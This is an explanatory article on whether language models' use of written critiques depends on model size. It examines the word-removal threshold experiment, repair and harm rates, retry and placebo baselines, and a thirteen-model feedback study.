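# Separating a language model's use of feedback from its general ability

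## What does it mean to say that only large models use feedback?

A language model's first answer to a question is often not its best, so people commonly point out what is wrong with it and ask for another version. Developers have automated this routine, with the comments coming from a second model or from the one that gave the answer. Since 2022, several research groups have reported that the routine works only, or mainly, with large models. This could mean that large models have a separate ability to act on correction, which small models lack. It could equally be because larger models are better at most tasks, or because of how the experimenters graded the answers.

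### The loop and its vocabulary

In a simple recent version of this routine, from *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), a model (the "student") tries to solve a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an Olympiad mathematics question or a programming task. If the program rejects the attempt, a second model (the "teacher") comments on it in ordinary language. The student then tries again with the problem, its earlier attempt and the comment in its input, and the program checks the new attempt. This repeats until the student succeeds or runs out of attempts, with a limit of at most ten.

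A critique, or feedback, is a written message about a model's answer, meant to let the model revise it. A revision is the answer a model gives after seeing its earlier answer, with or without a critique, since an experimenter can just ask for another try. First-try accuracy is the share of problems a model solves before any feedback. It is the usual stand-in for base capability, or how well the model does the task without feedback.

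Feedback use is the part of a model's improvement that the content of the critique causes. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 problems on the first try and 55 after critiques. If it would have solved 50 after a bare request to try again, the critiques' content accounts for only 5 of the 15 additional solutions. Cupiał and colleagues list several ways a second attempt can succeed without help from the critique: the model draws a luckier sample, puts its answer into the right format, or benefits from the additional computation. In their experiments, improvement over several turns was often not evidence of feedback use.

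Developers scale a model up by increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the amount of computation in training, and the amount of training text. Parameters and computation tend to rise together within a family of models, so the parameter count often serves as shorthand for scale. A threshold is a model size below which an ability seems absent and above which it appears. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave this idea its standard form by calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of performance against scale, the curve stays near chance for a long stretch and then climbs.

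Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it brings no improvement over doing without it, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Revising after a critique is a technique, so a claim that it has a threshold needs performance curves across model sizes both with and without the critique. They also warn that the scale at which an ability first appears can change, since better training data or a different method may bring it out in a smaller model. In one example from their survey, a group found that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on written instructions did harm at 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, another group obtained the same instruction-following behaviour by fine-tuning smaller models of a different architecture.

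### The word-removal experiment

The best-known claim that only models above a certain size can use feedback comes from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022). *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* proposes a method for training a model on written comments, which carry more information than the usual judgement that one output is better than another. A model is given a text, a first output and a human's comment on that output, and writes many revisions. An automatic score is used to choose the revision closest in meaning to the comment, and the model is then trained on the chosen revisions. The method depends on the model being able to revise its output using the comment, so the researchers first tested which models could do this, on a task simple enough for a program to mark.

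The task was to remove particular insults from a sentence. A program drew between one and ten different offensive words from a list of 25 and built them into a sentence that also contained the words "nice person", so that something sensible would remain even if every insult had to be removed. The prompt contained the sentence and an instruction to remove one, two or three specific insults and leave the rest unchanged. In the appendix's example, the sentence calls somebody a jerk, a nice person and an idiot. The instruction is to remove "jerk", so the correct output keeps the nice person and the idiot. The model wrote a single output, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or a fragment of one). A program counted the output as correct only if it exactly matched a target sentence.

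There are 27 possible combinations of insults present and insults to remove. With 50 sentences for each, that makes 1,350 trials per model, which is consistent with the standard errors in the results.

The models were the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then sold access to (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci) and an InstructGPT version of each, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The group published the experiment again a year later, with slightly different numbers, in a longer study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). Each cell gives the percentage of exact matches, with its standard error.

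| Models | Ada (≈350M) | Babbage (≈1.3B) | Curie (≈6.7B) | Davinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2022 | 1 ± 0.3 | 1 ± 0.3 | 9 ± 0.8 | 39 ± 1.3 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 2 ± 0.3 | 3 ± 0.4 | 5 ± 0.6 | 36 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-3, 2023 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, 2023 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 1.3 |

No score changes by more than about one percentage point from one year to the next, and the pattern is the same. In 2023 the group calls the instruction-tuned models FeedME, leaves Ada's size blank, and lists Babbage's as 1 billion parameters.

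The sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI did not disclose them. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran the four models on standard language tests and compared their scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size. The scores of Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci matched those of the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not ironclad evidence.

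Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the 175-billion-parameter models incorporate feedback to a meaningful degree, so they used only that size for the rest of their work, on summaries of Reddit posts. The 2023 study repeats both the conclusion and the decision. This was a reasonable check before a larger experiment, because they needed a model that could revise and the test identified one that sometimes could.

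As evidence about a threshold the table is thinner than the conclusion. Curie and Davinci are 26-fold apart in size, and the experiment has no model between them, so the rise could have begun anywhere in that range. Nor does the curve lie flat below the gap, since plain GPT-3 goes from about 1 percent at the two smallest sizes to 8 or 9 percent at Curie. Davinci, for its part, fails more than three times in five. The further training in following instructions brought no clear gain at any size, and at Curie's size the tuned model did somewhat worse. If small models failed only for want of practice in obeying requests, one would expect that training to have helped. (The prompt breaks off in the middle of a sentence for the model to complete, however, which suits an untuned model.)

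The design also differs from the loop of answer, critique and revision because a program wrote the offensive sentence. The model never made a first try, so there is no first-try accuracy to compare with the score after the critique. There is also no condition in which the model revises without the message, though such a condition would have had little meaning here. Nobody can guess which three of ten insults to delete, so in most trials a correct output does depend on the content of the message. But the experiment cannot separate understanding the message from carrying out the edit. If the sentences follow the pattern of the printed example, a target with nine insults left in it has about thirty words, and the model must reproduce every one. In that example, the message asks for no change apart from the missing word, yet the printed target also lacks a comma that the original sentence has.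 If the marking program used the target as printed, a model that followed the message exactly would have failed.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) also reported, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, that larger models could improve their summaries using their own critiques. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar threshold for judging answers, with every model in Google's PaLM 2 family except the largest performing close to random guessing. Judging answers is a different ability from using feedback, since a model may write a sound critique and still be unable to act on one.

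### Three readings of the same result

The conclusion has not held up if it means that a model needs 175 billion parameters to use feedback. The thirteen models that Cupiał and colleagues tested in 2026 range from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, all smaller than Davinci, and on average they gained more from the best outside critiques than from trying again unaided. It is still an open question whether, within a given generation, larger models use feedback and smaller ones do not. There are three competing explanations for such a difference.

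One reading of the claim is that acting on a critique is a separate skill, which models below some size lack even on problems well within their ability. The model has to work out which part of its answer the comment refers to, change that part and keep the rest. If this reading is right, two models with equal first-try accuracy could improve by very different amounts after the same comments. The skill need not depend on size alone. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) treats it as distinct and trainable, and explicitly not as something that emerges.

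The capability reading does not require a separate ability to use feedback. Larger models do better on nearly everything, and correcting an answer is one more task that draws on the same knowledge and care. EleutherAI's measurements show how much the four GPT-3 models differed on tasks without critiques. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage, Ada scored 43.4 percent, Babbage 54.5, Curie 68.5 and Davinci 78.1. On LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the scores were 51.6, 62.4, 68.5 and 74.8. The models rank in the same order in the word-removal table. That does not prove that general ability caused the word-removal scores, but an experiment that varies only model size also varies general ability. If the capability reading is right, most of the difference in feedback use should disappear between models of equal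 base capability.

On the scoring reading, the jump comes from the metric. Exact match gives no credit for a sentence with one wrong token, and small improvements per token compound over a long output. A model that gets each of twenty tokens right 80% of the time will produce a perfect sentence about once in ninety attempts, while one that gets each token right 95% of the time will do so more than a third of the time. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that errors on different tokens are independent. Wei and colleagues themselves cautioned in 2022 that exact match on long targets can make steady progress look like emergence. If this explains the word-removal table, re-scoring the outputs with partial credit should show a smooth rise from Ada to Davinci.

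These readings are compatible. Exact match could exaggerate a real difference between small and large models, and that difference could come partly from general ability and partly from a skill in taking correction. The useful question is how much of the gap each reading explains.

### What a small model's owner needs to know

The answer matters most to someone considering using critiques to improve a small model, perhaps one that must run cheaply or on private hardware. Critiques take time and money to collect. In the 2023 study, annotators took about three minutes on average to write feedback on a summary, compared with about one minute to choose the better of two summaries. Data collection and human evaluation together cost $40,000.

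If using feedback is a skill that the small model lacks, critiques in its prompt won't help until someone trains that skill or switches to a larger model. Another option, which the method of Scheurer and colleagues allows, is to have a large model write the revisions and train the small one on the finished text, so that the small model never has to interpret a comment. Training the skill is worth trying first because Klissarov and colleagues found that, after practice on dialogues with a teacher, a smaller model nearly matched one that they describe as an order of magnitude larger.

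If base capability is the limit, it would be better to train the small model on the task itself than on using comments, and to keep critiques for problems it can nearly solve, where pointing out the mistake is enough. If the scoring rule created the apparent threshold, the small model may already be using part of each comment, and it would make sense to retest it with a measure that gives partial credit before training it further. Scheurer and colleagues had no need to examine this, since Davinci served their purpose. But they dropped the other three sizes after the word-removal test, so they did not test whether Curie, which matched the target in fewer than one trial in ten, could improve a summary when a person told it what was missing.

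## Why does accuracy after feedback rise with size even if the use of feedback does not?

A model's accuracy after feedback counts every problem it ends up getting right, including those it solved before receiving any feedback. A larger model solves more problems on the first try, so even if it is no better at using feedback, its accuracy afterward will also be higher unless revision makes many of its correct answers wrong.

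### Splitting the score

Suppose a model answers a set of problems, receives critiques and answers again. Let *a* be its first-try accuracy. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after revision, and the harm rate, *h*, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. The model keeps a(1 − h) of its first successes and adds (1 − a)r from its first failures, so

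accuracy after feedback = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

and, subtracting the starting score,

gain = (1 − a)r − ah.

This split holds for any set of before-and-after results, because it only counts answers that changed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, gave an early version for models that review their own answers. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, use the terms repair rate and harm rate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, extends the split to any extra model call that changes an existing answer, and stresses that it is an exact identity, not a theory of why answers change.

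Take two models that both repair 30 percent of their errors. The small one starts at 0.2 and the large one at 0.8.

| Model | First try | After, no harm | Gain | After, 5% harm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The large model has much higher final accuracy, but the small model's accuracy rises four times as much after feedback. Both models correct exactly the same fraction of their errors, so neither comparison shows which is better at using feedback. Researchers will tend to find that feedback works best for large models if they report final accuracy, and for small models if they report raw gains.

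One pair of models that Yang and colleagues tested closely matches the invented pair. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Their revision prompt only asked the question again, so the figures illustrate the accounting and are not evidence about critiques. All figures are percentages.

| Model | First try | After revision | Repair rate | Harm rate |
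|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 48.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek, 67B | 82.4 | 82.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 91.9 | 92.4 | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 |

The larger model is more accurate after feedback in every family. Its repair rate is slightly higher in one family and lower in the other two, but its harm rate is lower in all three. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger model did repair far more of its errors in all three families (for Llama 3, 49.3 percent against 29.8). However, these questions have only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer repairs it.

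### Why harm costs a strong model more

In the example, a harm rate of 5 percent reduced the small model's gain by one point and the large model's by four, because the large model had four times as many right answers to lose. At a harm rate of 7.5 percent, the large model's gain would be zero.

In general, revision raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). Reitich calculates that, to break even, a model that starts at 75 percent accuracy must repair errors at three times the rate at which it spoils right answers, and one that starts at 95 percent must do so at nineteen times the rate. If the stronger model spoils more than one right answer in nineteen, it loses accuracy even if it repairs every error. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) gives the ratio at 90 percent as nine, so a model twice as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one would still lose accuracy.

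Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured self-revision in 29 models with downloadable weights. Llama 3.1 70B, answering BoolQ, repaired 122 of its 349 errors, or 35.0 percent. It also overturned 159 of 2,921 right answers, a harm rate of only 5.4 percent, and lost 1.1 points overall. Llama 3.1 8B had the same 35.0 percent repair rate on GSM8K and a much worse harm rate, 19.1 percent, yet it gained 25.5 points. The difference is that the 8B model started at 17.4 percent. (That is suspiciously low, given that Yang and colleagues measured the earlier Llama 3 8B at 71.0 percent on the same test. Some of the repairs may have fixed the form of an answer and not its arithmetic.)

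The same arithmetic applies to current models. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator undermine a research recommendation. On a second look, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, and its judgement score rose by twelve points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, and its score rose by one point.

You often can't tell from published totals how many answers a model corrected and how many it spoiled. Reitich revisits a well-known 2024 result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Nine answers were wrong at first. GPT-4 may have corrected none of them and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen. The drop of eight is consistent with any correction rate from 0 to 100 percent, so it shows that the review did more harm than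 good but not whether GPT-4 can correct its mistakes.

### Why the repair rate misleads too

Comparing models by repair rate alone, instead of by accuracy or gains, can also mislead. The repair rate is an average over the errors a model makes, and those errors differ between models. Stronger models have usually solved the easy problems on the first try, so the ones left to repair are mostly hard.

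Suppose two models use feedback equally well. On a test of 50 easy and 50 hard problems, each repairs 60 percent of its errors on easy problems and 10 percent of its errors on hard ones after a critique. The small model fails 40 easy problems and all 50 hard ones, then repairs 24 easy and 5 hard, or 29 of 90 (32 percent). The large model fails 5 easy problems and 40 hard ones, then repairs 3 easy and 4 hard, or 7 of 45 (16 percent). The large model's overall repair rate is half the small model's, although their rates are the same on each kind of problem. To reach 32 percent overall, the large model would have to repair about 29 percent of its errors on hard problems, nearly three times the small model's rate on those problems.

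Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, argues that this happens with real models. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94 percent right at first and repaired 5 of its 30 errors (16.7 percent) when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 Turbo (66 percent right) repaired 26.8 percent of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku (70 percent right) repaired 29.1 percent. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Thirty errors are too few to estimate a repair rate precisely, and DeepSeek's confidence interval (6 to 35 percent) contains all of GPT-3.5's (20 to 34). The error categories are also uncertain because Li had each model classify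 its own errors.

Hou and colleagues, by contrast, trained a small model to write a short hint for a question about a photograph, which a larger model then read before answering. Across 17 pairings of a model with a set of questions, the gain from the hint shrank as first-try accuracy rose, but the repair rate did not fall and may have risen slightly (a correlation of +0.41, which could be chance). They conclude that strong models gain less because they have fewer errors left to correct, not because their errors are harder to correct.

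That conclusion depends on pooling four question sets. The pairings with low first-try accuracy come mostly from the harder sets, where the same models score worse, so much of the comparison is between hard and easy questions rather than weak and strong models. Within A-OKVQA alone, however, Claude 4.5 Haiku corrected 49 percent of its errors after hints, while the larger Claude 4.5 Opus corrected 38 percent. The share corrected fell from 62 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 28 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 46 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 30 percent for GPT-5.2.

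Hou and colleagues also ran a condition closer to the ordinary feedback loop, in which a more capable model from the same family criticised the first answer. The decline was steeper in this condition, from 45 to 13 percent for the Claude pair, from 43 to 6 percent for the Gemini pair and from 45 to 3 percent for the GPT pair, where GPT-5.2 corrected only about 3 of its 112 errors.

Harder remaining errors would produce this pattern, but so would two features of the design. First, Hou and colleagues trained the hint writer on the mistakes of the three smaller models, so its hints suited those models best. Second, a critic helps less when the model it critiques is nearly as capable. GPT-5 Nano's critic was the much stronger GPT-5 Mini, whereas GPT-5.2's critic was GPT-5.2 Pro, which is closer to it in ability.

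Reitich ran a controlled test of how the mix of easy and hard problems matters, using arithmetic expressions nested to five depths. One model solved each problem after reading another model's worked solution, and Reitich used the repair and harm rates on some problems to predict accuracy on others. When the five depths were equally common, predictions from a single pair of rates for all depths were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When Reitich changed the proportions so that every problem had the same depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8. A repair rate measured on one mix of easy and hard problems is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, and the mix always differs between two models' leftover errors.

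The word-removal test by Scheurer and colleagues avoids both of these problems. Every sentence in it starts out wrong and every model receives the same kinds of sentence, so *a* is zero and the score is the repair rate on a common set of errors. The rise in score from Ada to Davinci must therefore come from how the models revise or from the scoring, since first-try successes and a changing mix of errors are ruled out.

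### Three abilities inside one revision

Suppose a model has to find the price of £240 of goods with a 15 percent discount and £12 for delivery. It adds the delivery charge first, takes 15 percent off the total and answers £214.20. The critique reads "the discount does not apply to delivery". The right answer is £204 plus £12, or £216.

A model can fail here in at least three ways. It may misunderstand the critique and drop the discount altogether, which gives £252. It may understand that it must discount only the goods but miscalculate, taking off £24 instead of £36 and answering £228. Or it may discount the goods correctly but leave out the delivery charge, which gives £204. All three count as failed repairs, but the model lacks a different ability in each case: understanding the critique, carrying out the correction, or leaving the correct parts alone.

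*LLM Code Customization with Visual Results* (2025) gives an idea of how such failures divide. The model was given code written by someone else and an instruction to change the drawing it produces. Of 300 edits that ran without error, 225 were wrong. In 67 of these, the model did not find the feature it was supposed to change, and in 20 it did not understand the instruction or the code. In 65 it found the right feature but made the wrong edit, and in 19 it made the requested change but also altered unrelated parts. The rest were partial edits or no edit at all. No single weakness dominates, and any of them could keep a small model's repair rate near zero.

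The ability to leave correct parts alone affects both the harm rate and the repair rate. Changing a correct first answer to a wrong one raises the harm rate. When the first answer was wrong in one step, spoiling another step lowers the repair rate. This ability also seems to depend heavily on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama 3 8B to look for errors, its average repair rate on three tests rose from 29 to 49 percent, but its harm rate rose from 9 to 32 percent. A prompt that stressed confidence in right answers lowered both. Much of what looks like skill at repair may be willingness to change an answer, so a fair comparison needs to consider both rates.

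Extra material can also do damage. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when shown only the task and its program, and 100 when Reitich added material written by another model. Pass-or-fail scores miss milder damage, such as unnecessary rewriting. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines 530 repairs by leading models that passed the tests but changed far more of a nearly correct program than the fix required. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve the original code helped, which suggests that they could limit their edits but had not understood that they should.

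### Does carrying out the correction count as using feedback?

Working out 15 percent of £240 is an ordinary arithmetic problem. A model that can't do it when asked directly will also fail to do it after the critique. In this sense, the ability to carry out a correction is part of base capability, because the critique narrows the problem but the model still has to solve what is left.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) shows the extreme case, with a system that checks a model's factual claims as the model writes. If the system flags a false claim and supplies the reference value, the model can correct the claim. If the system only flags the claim, the model has to produce the fact itself. For an obscure compound it never learned about, its chance of doing so is close to zero, so better error detection does not improve accuracy.

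Carrying out the correction arguably still counts as using feedback, even though it takes general ability. A model that reads the comment about delivery and arrives at £216 has improved because of the critique, and it needed the arithmetic to do so. For someone deciding whether to pay for critiques, only the total effect matters. A strict definition that excludes this step could also leave nothing to measure, because it would be hard to find a critique that takes no competence to apply.

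The argument against counting the ability to carry out corrections as feedback use is that "small models can't use feedback" would then be true of any task that small models find difficult. A size threshold for feedback use would therefore add little to what we already know from their first-try accuracy.

The broad definition suits a decision about whether feedback is worth buying. The narrow one suits the claim that size brings a separate skill, and anyone who makes that claim has to show that the small models could have carried out the correction. A direct check would be to pose the narrowed problem on its own, such as "what is 15 percent of £240?", and to count only the revisions for which the model answers it correctly. Scheurer and colleagues could have asked Ada and Babbage, the two smallest models, to copy the target sentence word for word. If the models had failed at that, their scores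 near 1 percent would not show how well they understood the instruction.

How much a model must rely on its base capability also depends on the critique. If it is told only "Your answer is wrong", it must find and fix the error itself, but if it is told "the goods cost £204 after the discount", it has only one addition left to do. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether their first answer was right. They kept answers they were told were right 97 to 99.9 percent of the time, but how often they fixed answers they were told were wrong varied from model to model. Reitich notes more generally that repair and harm rates depend on the combination of model, task, input and scoring rule, not on the model alone. A small model that seems unable to use terse comments may therefore do well with detailed ones.

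## How much of the gain would come from trying again without the critique?

Some of the answers that a model corrects after a critique would also have been corrected if it had tried again without one. Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones, so a model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next without any new information. Measuring the critique's effect therefore requires a retry baseline, the accuracy the model reaches with the same number of attempts and no critique.

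### Why wrong answers come right by themselves

Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on every attempt. It gets about 50 right the first time. If it retries its failures, it solves about 25 of them, which is a repair rate of 50 percent with no new information. The model has not improved. Its score rises because it retries only the failures, an effect called regression to the mean. If it retried all 100 problems, it would also get about 25 of its earlier successes wrong, and its total would stay at about 50.

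How much a model regains depends on how its successes are spread. Let *m* be its first-try accuracy and *v* the variance, across problems, of its chance of solving each one. A single retry then repairs, on average, this share of the failures:

m − v/(1 − m)

If all problems are equally hard for the model, *v* is zero and the repair rate from retrying equals first-try accuracy, so it rises from 20 to 80 percent as accuracy does. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, *v* is at its maximum, m(1 − m), and retrying repairs no errors. Real models fall between these extremes. A larger model can therefore have a higher repair rate than a smaller one just because it is more accurate, unless the problems it still fails are ones it can almost never solve.

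Models are quite inconsistent when they attempt the same problem repeatedly. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) had three models answer 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems five times each. Qwen3-30B was right 62.4 percent of the time but got only 796 problems (29 percent) right on all five runs, so more than half of its right answers were to problems that it also got wrong at least once. The study tested a program that checks equations while the model is writing and interrupts it when one is false. To see which problems benefited, the researchers sorted them by the number of correct answers in four runs and measured accuracy on the fifth, because sorting and scoring on the same runs would have made the weakest group seem to improve even without the interruptions. For Qwen3-30B, about 82 percent of the net gain came from problems that it had solved in one,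 two or three of the four runs. The interruptions mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, which are also the problems where another attempt can help.

In many feedback experiments, a checker ends the exchange as soon as the answer is correct. The harm rate is zero by design, because the model never gets a chance to spoil a right answer, and accuracy can only rise with more attempts. Someone guessing blindly on a four-option quiz would reach 94 percent after ten attempts under this rule. The model can also infer from a request for another attempt that its last answer was wrong. A user without a checker can't tell which answers to send back, and so would not get these gains.

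The other two ways a second attempt can improve, fixing the answer's format and using more computation, depend less on luck. In the experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, the student had to put a mathematical answer in a marked box and a grid puzzle's solution in a fixed data format. They track the improvement from the first attempt to the second separately, because a very large one can be a sign of formatting trouble. Their students could write up to 8,192 tokens per attempt on most tasks, so ten attempts allow ten times as much working, and a model that sees its previous attempt can build on whatever was sound in it.

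### Four things to compare a critique with

Researchers separate these effects from feedback use by giving a model everything except the critique. What that includes varies, and the table lists the usual choices from least to most strict.

| Control | What the model sees | What it removes from the critique's apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | The problem only | Luck and extra computation |
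| Revision without a critique | The problem and its earlier answer | Also the effect of seeing the earlier answer |
| Irrelevant critique | The same, with a comment that does not apply | Also the effect of any text that looks like a comment |
| Self-written critique | The same, with the model's own comment | Also whatever the model could have noticed itself |

When comparing a critique with fresh attempts, it is difficult to decide what to hold equal. An experimenter can match the number of answers, the tokens written or the total computation, and a critique adds to the last two. *FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched the number of answers. It used DeepSeek-R1 to translate competition problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. If a translation failed, the model tried again, either with the error message or without it. Of 57 problems, 52 ended with an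 accepted translation with the error messages and 46 without them.

The type of error message made a large difference. On translations rejected as invalid Lean, the second attempt succeeded 4 times with the message and 3 times without. On translations that were valid but seemed to change the problem's meaning, it succeeded 8 times with the message and never without. However, DeepSeek-R1 itself judged whether the meaning had changed, so some of the eight may have been wrongly accepted. Repeating the whole procedure five times per problem instead of once raised the accepted total from 34 to 52, three times the improvement from the error messages.

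Stricter controls are not necessarily harder to beat. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three programming models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases, each pairing a model with a task it had failed eight times in a row. In every condition, the model could write four more programs per case. A case counted as solved if any of the four passed both the ordinary tests and a further set that never appeared in the prompt.

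| What the model saw | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The task only | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program and tests it had failed | 26 |

The abstract gives the two totals of 26, and the other two follow from the differences it reports. The generic advice was a placebo with the same layout and number of bullet points as the list of failed tests, but it contained nothing about the task.

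Showing these models their own failed program made them do much worse than starting afresh, and the real test results only brought them back to the level of a fresh start. Whether a model of a billion parameters "uses feedback" therefore depends on the control. It does when compared with the placebo, since the content of the message accounted for 15 additional cases, but the message gave no gain over fresh attempts. A claim about feedback use should rest on the placebo comparison, while a developer deciding how to spend a fixed budget should use the comparison with fresh attempts.

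The placebo result is fragile, though. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the difference between real results and generic advice reversed, and in follow-up experiments the two most promising kinds of content did no better than a placebo. Prompt length also differed between conditions, since prompts containing a program had about three times as many characters as the bare task.

A failed answer may hurt the next attempt because the model copies it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that operate software tools and tend to repeat a call that has just failed. When it replaced the model's own failed call with a failed call from elsewhere, most of the tendency to repeat disappeared. Some remained, probably because the substitute shared most of its tokens with the original. For a model that copies what it sees, revision without a critique is a weak control, and a critique can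 look useful merely because it stops the copying.

An irrelevant critique is a fairer test only if it is harmless. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 pick out the lies in 102 conversations from the strategy game Diplomacy. GPT-4 commented on each set of picks and then used the comments to revise them. Shuffling the comments between conversations made the revised picks worse. Replacing the comments with the text "No feedback." gave picks that were slightly, but not significantly, better than GPT-3's. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from the content of the comments, and the "No feedback." result supports this. The shuffled comments are weaker evidence because some of the difference between real and shuffled comments comes from the harm the shuffled ones do. A comment that calls message 6 a lie in one conversation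 will mislead the model about message 6 in another.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a more careful placebo. A model writes test inputs meant to expose faults in programs, and the real feedback lists which faults each earlier input caught. The placebo uses the same template, the same amount of history and the same number of caught faults, but assigns the faults and inputs at random. It also uses as many model calls as the real feedback, while the study's third condition, independent attempts, uses a slightly different number.

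A critique that the model writes itself has real content, so any gain over a placebo counts as feedback use. Self-critique is useful as a control for what an outside critic adds. If the outside critic's comments help no more than the model's own, they have added nothing the model couldn't have found by spending the same effort checking its work.

### Thirteen models, ten attempts

Cupiał and colleagues used two of these controls on a larger scale than anyone else cited here. Their thirteen models come from four families, Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, and each served as both student and teacher, making 169 pairings per task. The tasks were 512 Olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, 512 programming problems from Codeforces, 300 Linguini puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages and 400 ARC-AGI1 puzzles, in which the student infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Teachers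 did not have the answer and were instructed not to reveal it if they worked it out.

In the retry condition, the student received only a request to correct its solution. In the self-feedback condition, the student wrote its own feedback. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over students, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets. The "average teacher" column covers all thirteen teachers, including the student.

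| Task | Retry | Self-feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 52.1 (+28.3) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
| Codeforces | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 60.4 (+27.2) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| Linguini | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 14.4 (+10.7) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI1 | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 27.8 (+17.8) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying alone produced 43 to 56 percent of the gain that students made with their best teacher. Reporting only the last column would therefore make the critiques' contribution look about twice as large as it was. Compared with retrying alone, the students' own comments added little on Linguini and 4 to 9 points on the other tasks.

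Most of the gain over ten attempts came in the first five, which accounted for 70.8 to 86.8 percent of it, depending on the task. The second attempt alone accounted for 30.5 to 58.1 percent. Retrying without comments produces the same pattern, because the problems that a model can nearly solve drop out first. For example, a model with a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt would make half of its gain from retrying on the second attempt. The early gains therefore don't show that the first comment provides most of the useful information.

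The best-teacher column overstates the gain from feedback. For each student, the researchers picked the teacher with the highest final score and reported that same score, so it reflects luck as well as good teaching. With 512 problems and a score near 50 percent, chance alone moves a result by about 2 points either way. If all thirteen teachers were equally good and their results varied independently, the highest score would be nearly 4 points above the average. The actual bias should be smaller, since every teacher faced the same problems. The best teacher beat retrying by 9.6 to 16.6 points, so luck can't explain the whole lead. On Omni-MATH, Gemma 4 26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students, which would be unlikely if luck alone decided the ranking.

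Averaging over teachers avoids this selection, and retrying produced 65 to 73 percent of the gain in that column. But the average errs in the other direction because it includes teachers as weak as Llama 1B, which nobody would choose. Someone who picked a strong teacher in advance could expect a result between the two.

In the paper's text, self-feedback changed final accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points relative to retrying, with retrying slightly ahead on Linguini. In its table, self-feedback is ahead on Linguini by 0.6 points. The results for individual students add up to the table's figures, so the text probably describes an earlier version of the data. The discrepancy is unimportant because the two methods are close on Linguini in either case.

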